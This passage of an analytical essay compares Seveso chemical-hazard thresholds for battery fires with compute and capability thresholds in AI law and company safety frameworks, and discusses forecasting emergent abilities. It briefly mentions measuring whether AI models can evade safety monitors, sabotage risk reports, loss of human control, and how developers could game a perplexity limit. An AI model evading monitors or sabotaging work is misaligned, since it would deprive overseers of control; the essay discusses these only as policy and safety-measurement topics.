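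HSE and its counterpart in Northern Ireland also regard batteries as articles. An Irish minister told parliament in May 2024 that a battery is neither a substance nor a mixture under CLP, and that the Directive "consequently" does not apply to battery storage (Oireachtas, 2024).

Gajek (2024) disputes the label in *Flammability of Lithium-Ion Batteries and the Possibility of a Major Accident*, arguing that a battery's function depends on its construction and operating principle rather than its shape or appearance, and that it works only if its chemicals have particular properties. This argument is not very convincing, because the legal definition mentions design as well as shape, and construction is surely part of design.

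Gajek, who works at Poland's national institute for labour protection, also points to Note 5, under which operators assign material that CLP doesn't cover to the most analogous category. But Note 5 is about "dangerous substances", so relying on it assumes the point in dispute. A better argument is that Annex I already counts explosive articles, which shows that the Directive can regulate objects as well as chemicals. But this also suggests that lawmakers included articles when they meant to, and did so only for explosives.

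The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration takes the opposite view. It does not treat lithium-ion batteries as articles, because they can leak, spill or break in normal use and in foreseeable emergencies, and expose people to chemicals. This approach takes account of how a battery behaves when it fails, whereas the European definition depends only on what makes it work. Under the European wording, the regulators who treat batteries as articles probably have the better case.

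However, the Irish answer relies too heavily on classifying batteries as articles. The generated-substances rule could still apply, because hydrogen fluoride is a dangerous substance whatever burned to produce it. Edmund Fordham and David Melville, physicists who criticise large battery projects in England, argue on these grounds that the rule applies to battery sites whether or not batteries are articles. Gajek agrees and finds this part of the question uncontroversial. Gajek thinks the important question is whether a fire could generate as much as 5 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride, the lower-tier quantity.

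One possible reply is that the rule covers loss of control in an "installation", and a site that contains only articles arguably has none, because nobody uses or stores dangerous substances there. On that reading, substances generated in a fire would not count. The German 2% precondition leads to the same result, since a site with no dangerous substances in normal operation can't exceed the 2% threshold.

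This reading is coherent, but it exempts sites that become dangerous only in an accident. It also implies that nobody uses or stores a dangerous substance in a container that holds nearly 6 tonnes of electrolyte. Woiwode and Brückner don't rely on this reading. They accept that a technical fault could set the batteries on fire, and they calculate what the fire would generate.

### The Kölsa calculation

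The project would use containers from two manufacturers, CATL and JinKO. A CATL container weighs about 45 tonnes, and batteries make up 55% to 65% of that. Woiwode and Brückner take the higher share, which gives 29.25 tonnes of batteries. Manufacturers keep the exact composition secret, so the engineers use what they believe is roughly the maximum share of each ingredient. They then apply the KAS-43 formation rates, under which all the fluorine becomes hydrogen fluoride and a tenth of the carbon becomes carbon monoxide.

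| Material in one CATL container | Tonnes | Hydrogen fluoride (tonnes) | Carbon monoxide (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite and other carbon | 7.97 | – | 1.86 |
| PVDF, a plastic binder | 1.47 | 0.915 | 0.13 |
| Electrolyte, including 0.88 tonnes of fluorine-containing salt | 5.85 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Total, as rounded in the assessment | | 1.61 | 2.57 |

The containers would stand in pairs, and the engineers assume that a fire burns both containers in a pair completely. It would then generate 3.22 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride and 5.14 tonnes of carbon monoxide, whose lower-tier quantities as toxic substances are 5 and 50 tonnes. The health sum is:

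3.22/5 + 5.14/50 = 0.644 + 0.1028 = 0.7468

Counting the carbon monoxide as a flammable gas gives a physical-hazard sum of 5.14/10 = 0.514. Both sums are below 1, so the site is outside the Directive.

Hydrogen fluoride dominates the health sum because it is in acute toxicity category 1 for skin contact. It is only in category 2 for inhalation, but the stricter category sets its qualifying quantity. Neighbours of a battery fire would mainly be at risk from breathing the gas. If only the inhalation category counted, the lower-tier quantity would be 50 tonnes instead of 5, and the health sum would fall to 0.17.

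### Why the fire stops at two containers

With a third container, the health sum is 4.83/5 + 7.71/50 = 1.12, and the site becomes lower-tier. In practice, a fire that spread beyond one pair of containers would reach another pair, and four containers would bring the health sum to 1.49 and the physical sum to 1.03. Eleven containers would be enough to make the site upper-tier.

Woiwode and Brückner rule out a fire in more than one pair because the project includes fire walls and gaps between the containers. They do not give the width of the gaps or the fire resistance of the walls, and they cite no test of how fire spreads between containers of these types. Their result depends entirely on this step, which they cover in one sentence per manufacturer.

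The step may still be right. Walls and gaps work without anything having to switch on, the kind of protection KAS-43 favours. A regulator could reasonably accept a wide gap or a solid wall as inherently safe, or both together as two independent safeguards. But their independence needs checking. Overheating cells release flammable gas, which can explode, and an explosion might damage a wall, even one that has passed a fire test, and throw burning material across a gap at the same time.

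Because of this assumption, the total number of containers on the site does not affect the calculation. A site with two hundred containers would get the same health sum as a site with two, provided that it separated them into pairs. An operator who stored hydrogen fluoride in two hundred tanks, however far apart, would have to count all of it. This difference in treatment makes some sense, because stored hydrogen fluoride is always present, while generated hydrogen fluoride exists only if a particular fire produces it. But it means that the result for batteries depends as much on the assumed size of the accident as on the inventory.

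Past fires show that batteries can burn in quantities of this order. Gajek describes a fire in June 2021 in a disused paper mill at Morris, Illinois, which contained about 83 tonnes (184,000 pounds) of lithium-ion batteries, slightly less than three CATL containers would hold. Firefighters did not know the batteries were there and at first used water, which made things worse. Officials evacuated between 3,000 and 5,000 people for more than three days. In January 2023, a fire in a warehouse with thousands of batteries near Rouen, France, spread to a neighbouring warehouse containing about 70,000 tyres. Neither warehouse was a Seveso site.

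These were indoor stores, and they are weak evidence of whether a properly designed wall would hold at Kölsa. They suggest, though, that a fire the size of three containers can be serious for the neighbours, and that the people who planned what to store in a building have not always considered what would happen if a fire spread beyond it.

### The other manufacturer's containers

For the JinKO containers, Woiwode and Brückner used the manufacturer's breakdown of a typical system, which stores 5 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. They calculate 1.675 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride and 1.43 tonnes of carbon monoxide per container, and a health sum of 0.7264 for two containers.

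The carbon monoxide figure is too low. According to the manufacturer's breakdown, each container has 5.124 tonnes of electrolyte solvent, consisting of two liquids that make up 6.1% and 12.2% of the total mass of the cells. The calculation uses only 0.94 tonnes. The engineers seem to have taken 6.1% and 12.2% of the solvent's mass instead of the cells' mass. They also put the carbon monoxide from this solvent at 45 kg, but the KAS-43 rate would give about 97 kg even for 0.94 tonnes.

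With the full amount of solvent, each container would generate about 1.9 tonnes of carbon monoxide. The health sum for two containers would rise to about 0.75, almost exactly the CATL figure, and the physical sum would rise from 0.28 to 0.38. The mistake therefore doesn't change the site's tier. With three JinKO containers, hydrogen fluoride alone would slightly exceed 5 tonnes.

The JinKO data also cast some doubt on the "maximum" shares used for CATL. Woiwode and Brückner assume that a battery is at most 5% binder and at most 20% electrolyte. JinKO's figures are 5.5% for binder and other plastics, and 21.5% for electrolyte including the salt. The excess is small, and treating all the plastic as PVDF is cautious, but the assumed shares are typical values rather than maximums.

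Anyone can find these problems, because the assessment is on Brandenburg's public consultation website for planning. That is better than letting an operator exclude a scenario privately, without having to show anyone the reasoning.

### How much hydrogen fluoride would form

Gajek suggests a simpler estimate that inspectors and planners could use. It assumes that hydrogen fluoride comes only from the electrolyte salt, lithium hexafluorophosphate, and that each unit of salt yields at most two molecules of it. Gajek expects the result to be a large overestimate.

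For a CATL container, this method gives about 0.23 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride, a seventh of the Kölsa figure. One reason is that Gajek's reactions turn only two of the six fluorine atoms in each unit of salt into hydrogen fluoride. The other four end up in other compounds, some of which can react further with water and release more hydrogen fluoride. The second reason is that the method ignores the binder, which provides more than half of the hydrogen fluoride in the Kölsa calculation. Gajek regards the binder as a minor source because there is much less of it than electrolyte, but most of the electrolyte is solvent, which contains no fluorine.

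Gajek's figure is therefore not an upper limit. If an authority adopted it anyway, the health sum would reach 1 when 11 containers burned instead of three. The site would still enter the lower tier at four containers, because carbon monoxide alone would bring the physical sum to 1.03.

Experiments have not settled which estimate is closer. Gajek cites a 2023 review by Rappsilber and colleagues, who compared 76 experimental papers and found that measurements of the heat and gases from burning cells varied widely. Kölsa would use lithium iron phosphate cells, which are generally considered safer than other types. In most experiments with flat pouch cells of this chemistry, fully charged cells released less hydrogen fluoride than discharged ones, possibly because their hotter reaction turned the gas into other fluorine compounds that the instruments missed. Some hydrogen fluoride also stuck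 to filters before it reached the instruments, so the measured values may be too low.

Article 3(12) counts what a fire generates, but air measurements at real fires show only what people nearby might breathe. At the Rouen fire, the authorities took readings at 28 points and reported that hydrogen fluoride stayed at zero. A fire officer explained that the smoke was rising very high and dispersing well. Because the evidence on how much a fire generates is uncertain, it is reasonable to use the full mass-balance limit, as KAS-43 does, even though a real fire would probably produce less.

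### Sunnica and the official positions

In Britain the dispute has mostly come up in planning cases. Sunnica is a 500-megawatt solar farm with battery storage, planned on more than 2,400 acres around villages in eastern England. Fordham and other opponents argued that its batteries could generate enough toxic gas to require controls on hazardous substances. The energy secretary nevertheless granted consent on 12 July 2024, according to Cambridgeshire County Council's *Sunnica Energy Farm*.

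The argument failed to stop the project, but the consent isn't an authoritative ruling on Article 3(12), because permission to build a battery doesn't determine its tier. After a consultation that ended in January 2026, the government changed the consent to allow a new route for cables into a substation, but this change didn't address the question either. Construction had not started by then, so no operator has yet had to decide whether the finished site needs a Seveso notification.

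British ministers have said that several bodies are responsible for battery safety under general law. In February 2025 an energy minister replied to the MP Helen Whately, who had raised concerns about batteries at the Cleve Hill solar park in Kent. The minister named HSE as the regulator of battery storage, responsible for ensuring that installers and operators take the necessary measures from construction to decommissioning (UK government, 2025).

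HSE's *Battery energy storage systems* lists laws that apply to these sites, including the general duty to protect workers and the public, the rules on electricity at work, and regulations on fire and explosion risks from dangerous substances. A British battery site outside the Seveso regime is therefore still subject to several safety laws, but not to the duties that come with a tier, such as notification and, in the upper tier, a safety report.

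Fire services have to plan for these fires whatever the answer. The National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC) guidance for them, *Grid scale energy storage system planning*, covers open-air lithium battery installations of 1 MWh or more, so a single JinKO container would have five times the minimum capacity. The guidance is not legal advice and doesn't change anyone's legal duties. Fire chiefs can ask a developer for wider gaps or better access, but their guidance can't put a site in a tier.

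There still seems to be no common European method for counting what a battery fire generates. The obvious place to agree on one at EU level is the Seveso Expert Group, which has met about once a year. The latest meeting listed in *EU Activity Seveso*, published by the European Process Safety Centre (EPSC), was in Warsaw in February 2025. EPSC attends the meetings to present industry's view. The group could at least recommend whether to count gases from burning articles and how large a fire to assume.

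### The assumptions that decide the tier

The same CATL containers can fall almost anywhere in the Seveso system, depending on which assumptions the operator makes:

| Assumption | Lower-tier health sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries are articles, and gases from a fire don't count | 0 | Outside the Directive |
| Two containers burn, using Gajek's estimate for hydrogen fluoride | 0.20 | Outside |
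| Two containers burn, using KAS-43 | 0.75 | Outside |
| Three containers burn, using KAS-43 | 1.12 | Lower tier |
| Eleven containers burn, using KAS-43 | 4.11 | Upper tier |

Some of this range comes from disagreement about chemistry, most of which an agreed convention such as KAS-43 can remove. The definition of a battery and the size of the fire are harder to settle, and an expert in toxic gases has no special authority on either. The size of the fire needs to be estimated only if the definition includes gases from burning articles. The tier then depends mainly on how far the walls and gaps can be relied on to limit the fire.

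The choice of accident also greatly affects how many battery sites Seveso covers. On the JinKO figures, with the solvent corrected, the health sum reaches 1 at about 13 MWh of burning batteries, and the upper tier begins at about 54 MWh. Grid-scale sites often store hundreds of megawatt-hours, so a great many would need safety reports if operators had to assume that everything burns. If operators may assume that fire never spreads beyond one pair of containers, sites with these battery models would hardly ever come into scope, whatever their size.

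A more workable rule might use storage capacity. British guidance already uses similar measures. The UK government's *Health and safety in grid scale electrical energy storage systems* applies to systems with a power rating of 1 megawatt or more, and the fire chiefs' guidance uses energy. An operator knows a site's capacity in megawatt-hours before construction, and an inspector can check it without assuming a particular fire scenario. The EU could set lower-tier and upper-tier capacities for batteries, with different values for different chemistries, and leave walls and spacing to the safety report. That would take new legislation, because Annex I measures everything in tonnes. The rule would also regulate some well-separated sites more strictly than their likely fires would justify, as Seveso already does with well-separated tanks.

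## What AI laws and company frameworks count

Lawmakers mostly identify the most capable AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, which, like battery capacity, can be known in advance. They leave it largely to developers to decide which capabilities call for stronger safeguards.

### Computation and revenue

The laws measure training in *floating-point operations* (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. For an ordinary language model, a developer can estimate the total with a simple formula:

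C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words in the training text. Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The National Law Review explains that the most demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to PolicyRisk, the count includes fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). The hypothetical model would therefore be just below the threshold after its main training run, but another 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning would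 bring it under the law.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that a developer is covered once it has "initiated the training" of such a model. The statute also counts computation that the developer intends to use. California therefore counts computation that has not happened yet, but computation is an input, like stock that a Seveso operator expects to receive.

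Capabilities become relevant at the next stage, when a large developer has to publish a framework in which it sets its own thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, according to Mayer Brown (2025). It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models that it uses only internally.

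The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But computation determines whether a model is covered, so a model just below 10²⁶ operations stays out of scope even if its developer foresees a dangerous ability in it.

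Legislators considered a broader version of SB 53. A California Assembly committee's analysis lists amendments that excluded models below the compute threshold and folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the one for catastrophic risk. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from January 2027 and make recommendations to the legislature. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 mentions possible future risks from smaller systems, and recommends that later laws deal with them.

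New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

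The revenue test has no counterpart in Seveso, where a company with 25 tonnes of chlorine has the same duties whatever its revenue. The test spares small developers the cost of compliance, but revenue doesn't measure what a model can do.

### Capable models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these include some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some used considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN writes that the figure covers all stages of training. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, thinks Anthropic's largest models may well be above 10²⁶ operations.

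SB 53 attaches some duties to the developer and others to the model. If Anthropic has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it is a frontier developer and needs a framework. But the law requires a report at release only for frontier models, so a leading Claude model below the threshold would not legally need one. McCandlish said that because the rules relied on the threshold alone, they had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

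McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which weaken any fixed compute threshold. Suppose a model takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and researchers then find a way to get the same result with half as many. The new model takes 9 × 10²⁵ and falls outside California's definition, although it can do everything the old one could.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that such a low threshold could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold, but McCandlish's disclosure two days later suggests the gap is often much smaller. Sacks's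 concern about smaller developers is reasonable, but a revenue test would address most of it.

The episode also shows that compute thresholds are hard for outsiders to check in practice. An auditor with access could check the count, but laboratories usually keep it secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders had mostly overestimated Anthropic's figure until the company chose to publish it.

### The European Union

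The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) treats computation as evidence of capability. A *general-purpose* model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

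The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results, training data and number of users. This is an advantage over the American laws because it can catch a small model that turns out to be unusually capable. However, someone has to notice the capability first, which generally happens after the model exists. The Commission can also change the compute threshold without a full new law, which it can't do with Seveso's qualifying quantities.

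The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on health, safety and society. This wording is close to Article 3(12) of Seveso III, but the definition concerns the effects of a capable model rather than capabilities that might appear later.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further. Independent experts drafted it as a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. A signatory defines *systemic risk tiers*, which are measurable levels of risk based mainly on capability, and at least one has to be a tier that the model has not yet reached. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

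- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Two of its requirements concern capabilities that nobody has observed yet. Signatories must estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. They must also leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for evaluations that understate a model's ability and for improvements after testing.

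The Code therefore requires developers to forecast, but a forecast does not by itself move a model into a higher tier. The developer also defines the tiers, runs most of the tests and chooses the size of the margin. The equivalent under Seveso would be to let each chemical company propose its own qualifying quantities, provided it explained them to the authorities.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

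The large developers had capability thresholds before any of these laws required them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in their frameworks, in advance, which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. A typical example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. To measure it, evaluators can have novices attempt a simulation of some of the steps, let only half the novices use the model, and compare how often the two groups succeed.

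The companies revise these documents often. The versions that they published in 2025 all had some way of dealing with evidence that fell short of a threshold:

| Company and version | Thresholds | How the company dealt with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for more dangerous capabilities | Applied the higher level if it could not rule out that a model needed it; made informal forecasts of improvement before the next tests |
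| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High", which required safeguards before release, and "Critical", which required them during development too | Could treat a model as High without definitive evidence |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical Capability Levels | Set lower "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model reached the critical level |

Anthropic also required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in a model's *effective compute*, which adjusts computation for better algorithms, or after six months of improvements from further training and better ways of using the model. These triggers limit how far a model can progress between assessments, but it could still gain an unexpected capability before the next one.

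In all three frameworks, the developer does most of the measuring and makes the final decision. This approach depends on accurate tests. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, emphasised this in a 2025 call for research proposals and said it thought capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected.

### Claude Opus 4

The best-documented precautionary classification is Anthropic's decision of 22 May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The capability threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule this out for all its earlier models.

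In one of Anthropic's tests, participants who used Opus 4 to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as a control group with only the internet. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would mean a significant additional risk, and it judged the result too close to that figure to rule out the need for ASL-3. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved scores by a factor of only 1.7, and Anthropic released it under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

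Anthropic called the decision precautionary and provisional, and said it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous biological and chemical content, and tighter security against theft of the model. The company reserved the right to remove the safeguards if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

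Under this kind of rule, a developer must add safeguards unless it can rule out the danger, so a weak test leads to stricter treatment and gives the developer a reason to pay for a better one. If the developer had to prove the danger before adding safeguards, a weak test would favour lighter treatment. However, Anthropic applied the rule to Opus 4 after the model was finished and tested, so the uncertainty was about what the model could already do, not what it might learn later.

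Other developers soon made similar decisions. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biological risk in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition. Google found that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for help with such weapons, and added safeguards while it investigated.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it explained that quick tests could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but couldn't show that it was high either. Even a long laboratory trial had given ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The new policy dropped an earlier promise to stop training if the required safeguards weren't ready, and relied more on regular public risk reports.

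Anthropic had meanwhile used precaution for a second threshold, for models' ability to do AI research by themselves. For Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, it chose to write the sabotage risk report that the higher level required instead of deciding whether the model had reached that level. Precaution works well for acting before there is a clear answer, but less well if there never is one, because "we could not rule it out" eventually applies to every new model and no longer distinguishes between them.

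### A limit on perplexity

The newest proposal would replace many of these judgements with one number. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, calls for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts text.

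To calculate it, a developer gives the model text that it has not seen in training, and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For T tokens, the average is:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Researchers also call this figure the *loss*. They measure it after *pretraining*, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens (e^0.99 ≈ 2.7). A model at about 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 tokens, began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

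A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70. A limit just above that range would restrict models because of abilities that nobody has yet seen. None of the laws or company frameworks described above does this directly.

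There may be little time to agree on one. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

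Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but argued that it is a poor basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that it would push laboratories towards more *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks.

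The first objection has good evidence behind it. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many tests into one score, using a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model on a common scale, according to the explanatory notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

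| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum. A safety limit needs a maximum, and mass balance in chemistry provides a firm one, though it gives no minimum.

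Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later stages of training.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. The developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler versions could be hard to distinguish from ordinary technical choices, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens.

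Larsen and colleagues also worry about an "overhang". Under a limit, researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them, so capabilities could jump if the limit loosened or somebody broke it. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would allow more time and others could improve it. They think the third party could quite easily build a common test set. It would need one because each company now measures loss on its own text and in its own units.

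OpenAI's proposal lacks most of what a rule needs. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Developers have nothing to comply with until someone sets a figure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since Pachocki has published measurements and OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

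Kaplan would instead measure a model's overall capability after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the laboratories would verify the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that monitoring and AI's share of the work of building new models deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

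These are better measures of danger than loss, but developers would get the most important results later. Loss is available at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning has added most of the skills that concern Kaplan, whereas a capability score needs a trained model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately proposed that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. This would partly make up for the delay by giving them time to test the model first.

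## How well new AI capabilities can be foreseen

Developers can forecast fairly accurately how well a model will predict text before they train it. They can forecast its scores on particular tasks less reliably, and they have little basis for forecasting an ability that no smaller model has shown. Better prompts, tools and further training can then make the finished model more capable, so even a good forecast may be out of date within months of release.

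### Average error falls smoothly

Loss, the measure that OpenAI has proposed for limits on AI, tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers enlarge the model and its training text. Researchers call this curve a *scaling law*. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give its most widely used form, which can be written as:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to their losses. If α is 0.3, for example, each doubling of the parameters shrinks the second term by about 19%, so successive doublings reduce the loss by smaller but still predictable amounts.

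The curve is smooth, but fitting it takes a lot of work. Lourie and colleagues fitted theirs to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model with 268 million. A small model's loss depends heavily on technical settings, such as how much each training step changes the model. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not estimate a reliable curve. They got a rough curve with 64 combinations and an accurate one only with 256. Small errors also grow when researchers extend a curve a long way. The two most influential studies of scaling, from 2020 and 2022, reached different results on how to divide extra computation between parameters and data, and developers who followed the 2020 study gave their models too little data.

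Loss is still the easiest property of a model to forecast. Kaplan criticises it as a basis for limits but agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, it doesn't identify which abilities make up that strength. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance. A developer who has tested one model can therefore guess what another with the same loss will do, but has no model to compare with for a loss that none has yet reached.

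Pachocki's forecast of transformative capabilities at lower losses is about ability in general. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's figures by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some tests, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. If abilities really appear this way, a developer can't forecast them by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models, because those scores show no trend.

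Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. The model then completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
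| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. Improving the success rate on each step from 50% to 70% raises success on the whole task by less than three percentage points, while improving it from 80% to 95% raises it by 49 points. Researchers who give credit only for completed tasks will therefore see almost no progress and then a jump. If they score each step instead, they will see steady progress and may be able to forecast when the whole task will become feasible.

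This argument is convincing about measurement but less reassuring about safety. Building a weapon requires every step to work, so the jump from 11% to 60% is a real increase in danger, even though its cause was gradual. The same arithmetic magnifies forecasting errors. If a developer forecasts 90% success on each step and could be wrong by three points either way, the forecast for the whole task ranges from 25% to 48%. Real steps are also rarely independent or equally hard. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than p¹⁰. If it can't do one of the steps at all, its success rate on the whole task will be zero.

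Some jumps in capability also persist when the metric changes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. They repeated the training hundreds of times at each model size, changing only the *random seed*, which determines the model's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on long numbers and one that did poorly. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone could not explain them.

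The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model at each size would often have seen a sudden jump, because a run happened to fail at one size and succeed at the next.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in real language models. They made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, randomised part of each copy, and trained each one further on text that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. Others scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. With a model three times as large, all the copies learned the format.

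These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and retraining part of a model only approximates training it from scratch. Nobody can afford to train a leading model 80 times to check whether the pattern holds at that size. But the same expense means that a developer usually has only one run at each size, so a small model's failure to show an ability may be partly bad luck. Where some runs produce an ability and others of the same size do not, the best available forecast is a probability that the next model will have it.

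So each side in the dispute was right about some jumps in ability. A developer can foresee some of them by choosing a better metric, but others depend partly on chance, and it is hard to know beforehand which kind a new ability will be.

### Scores on particular tasks

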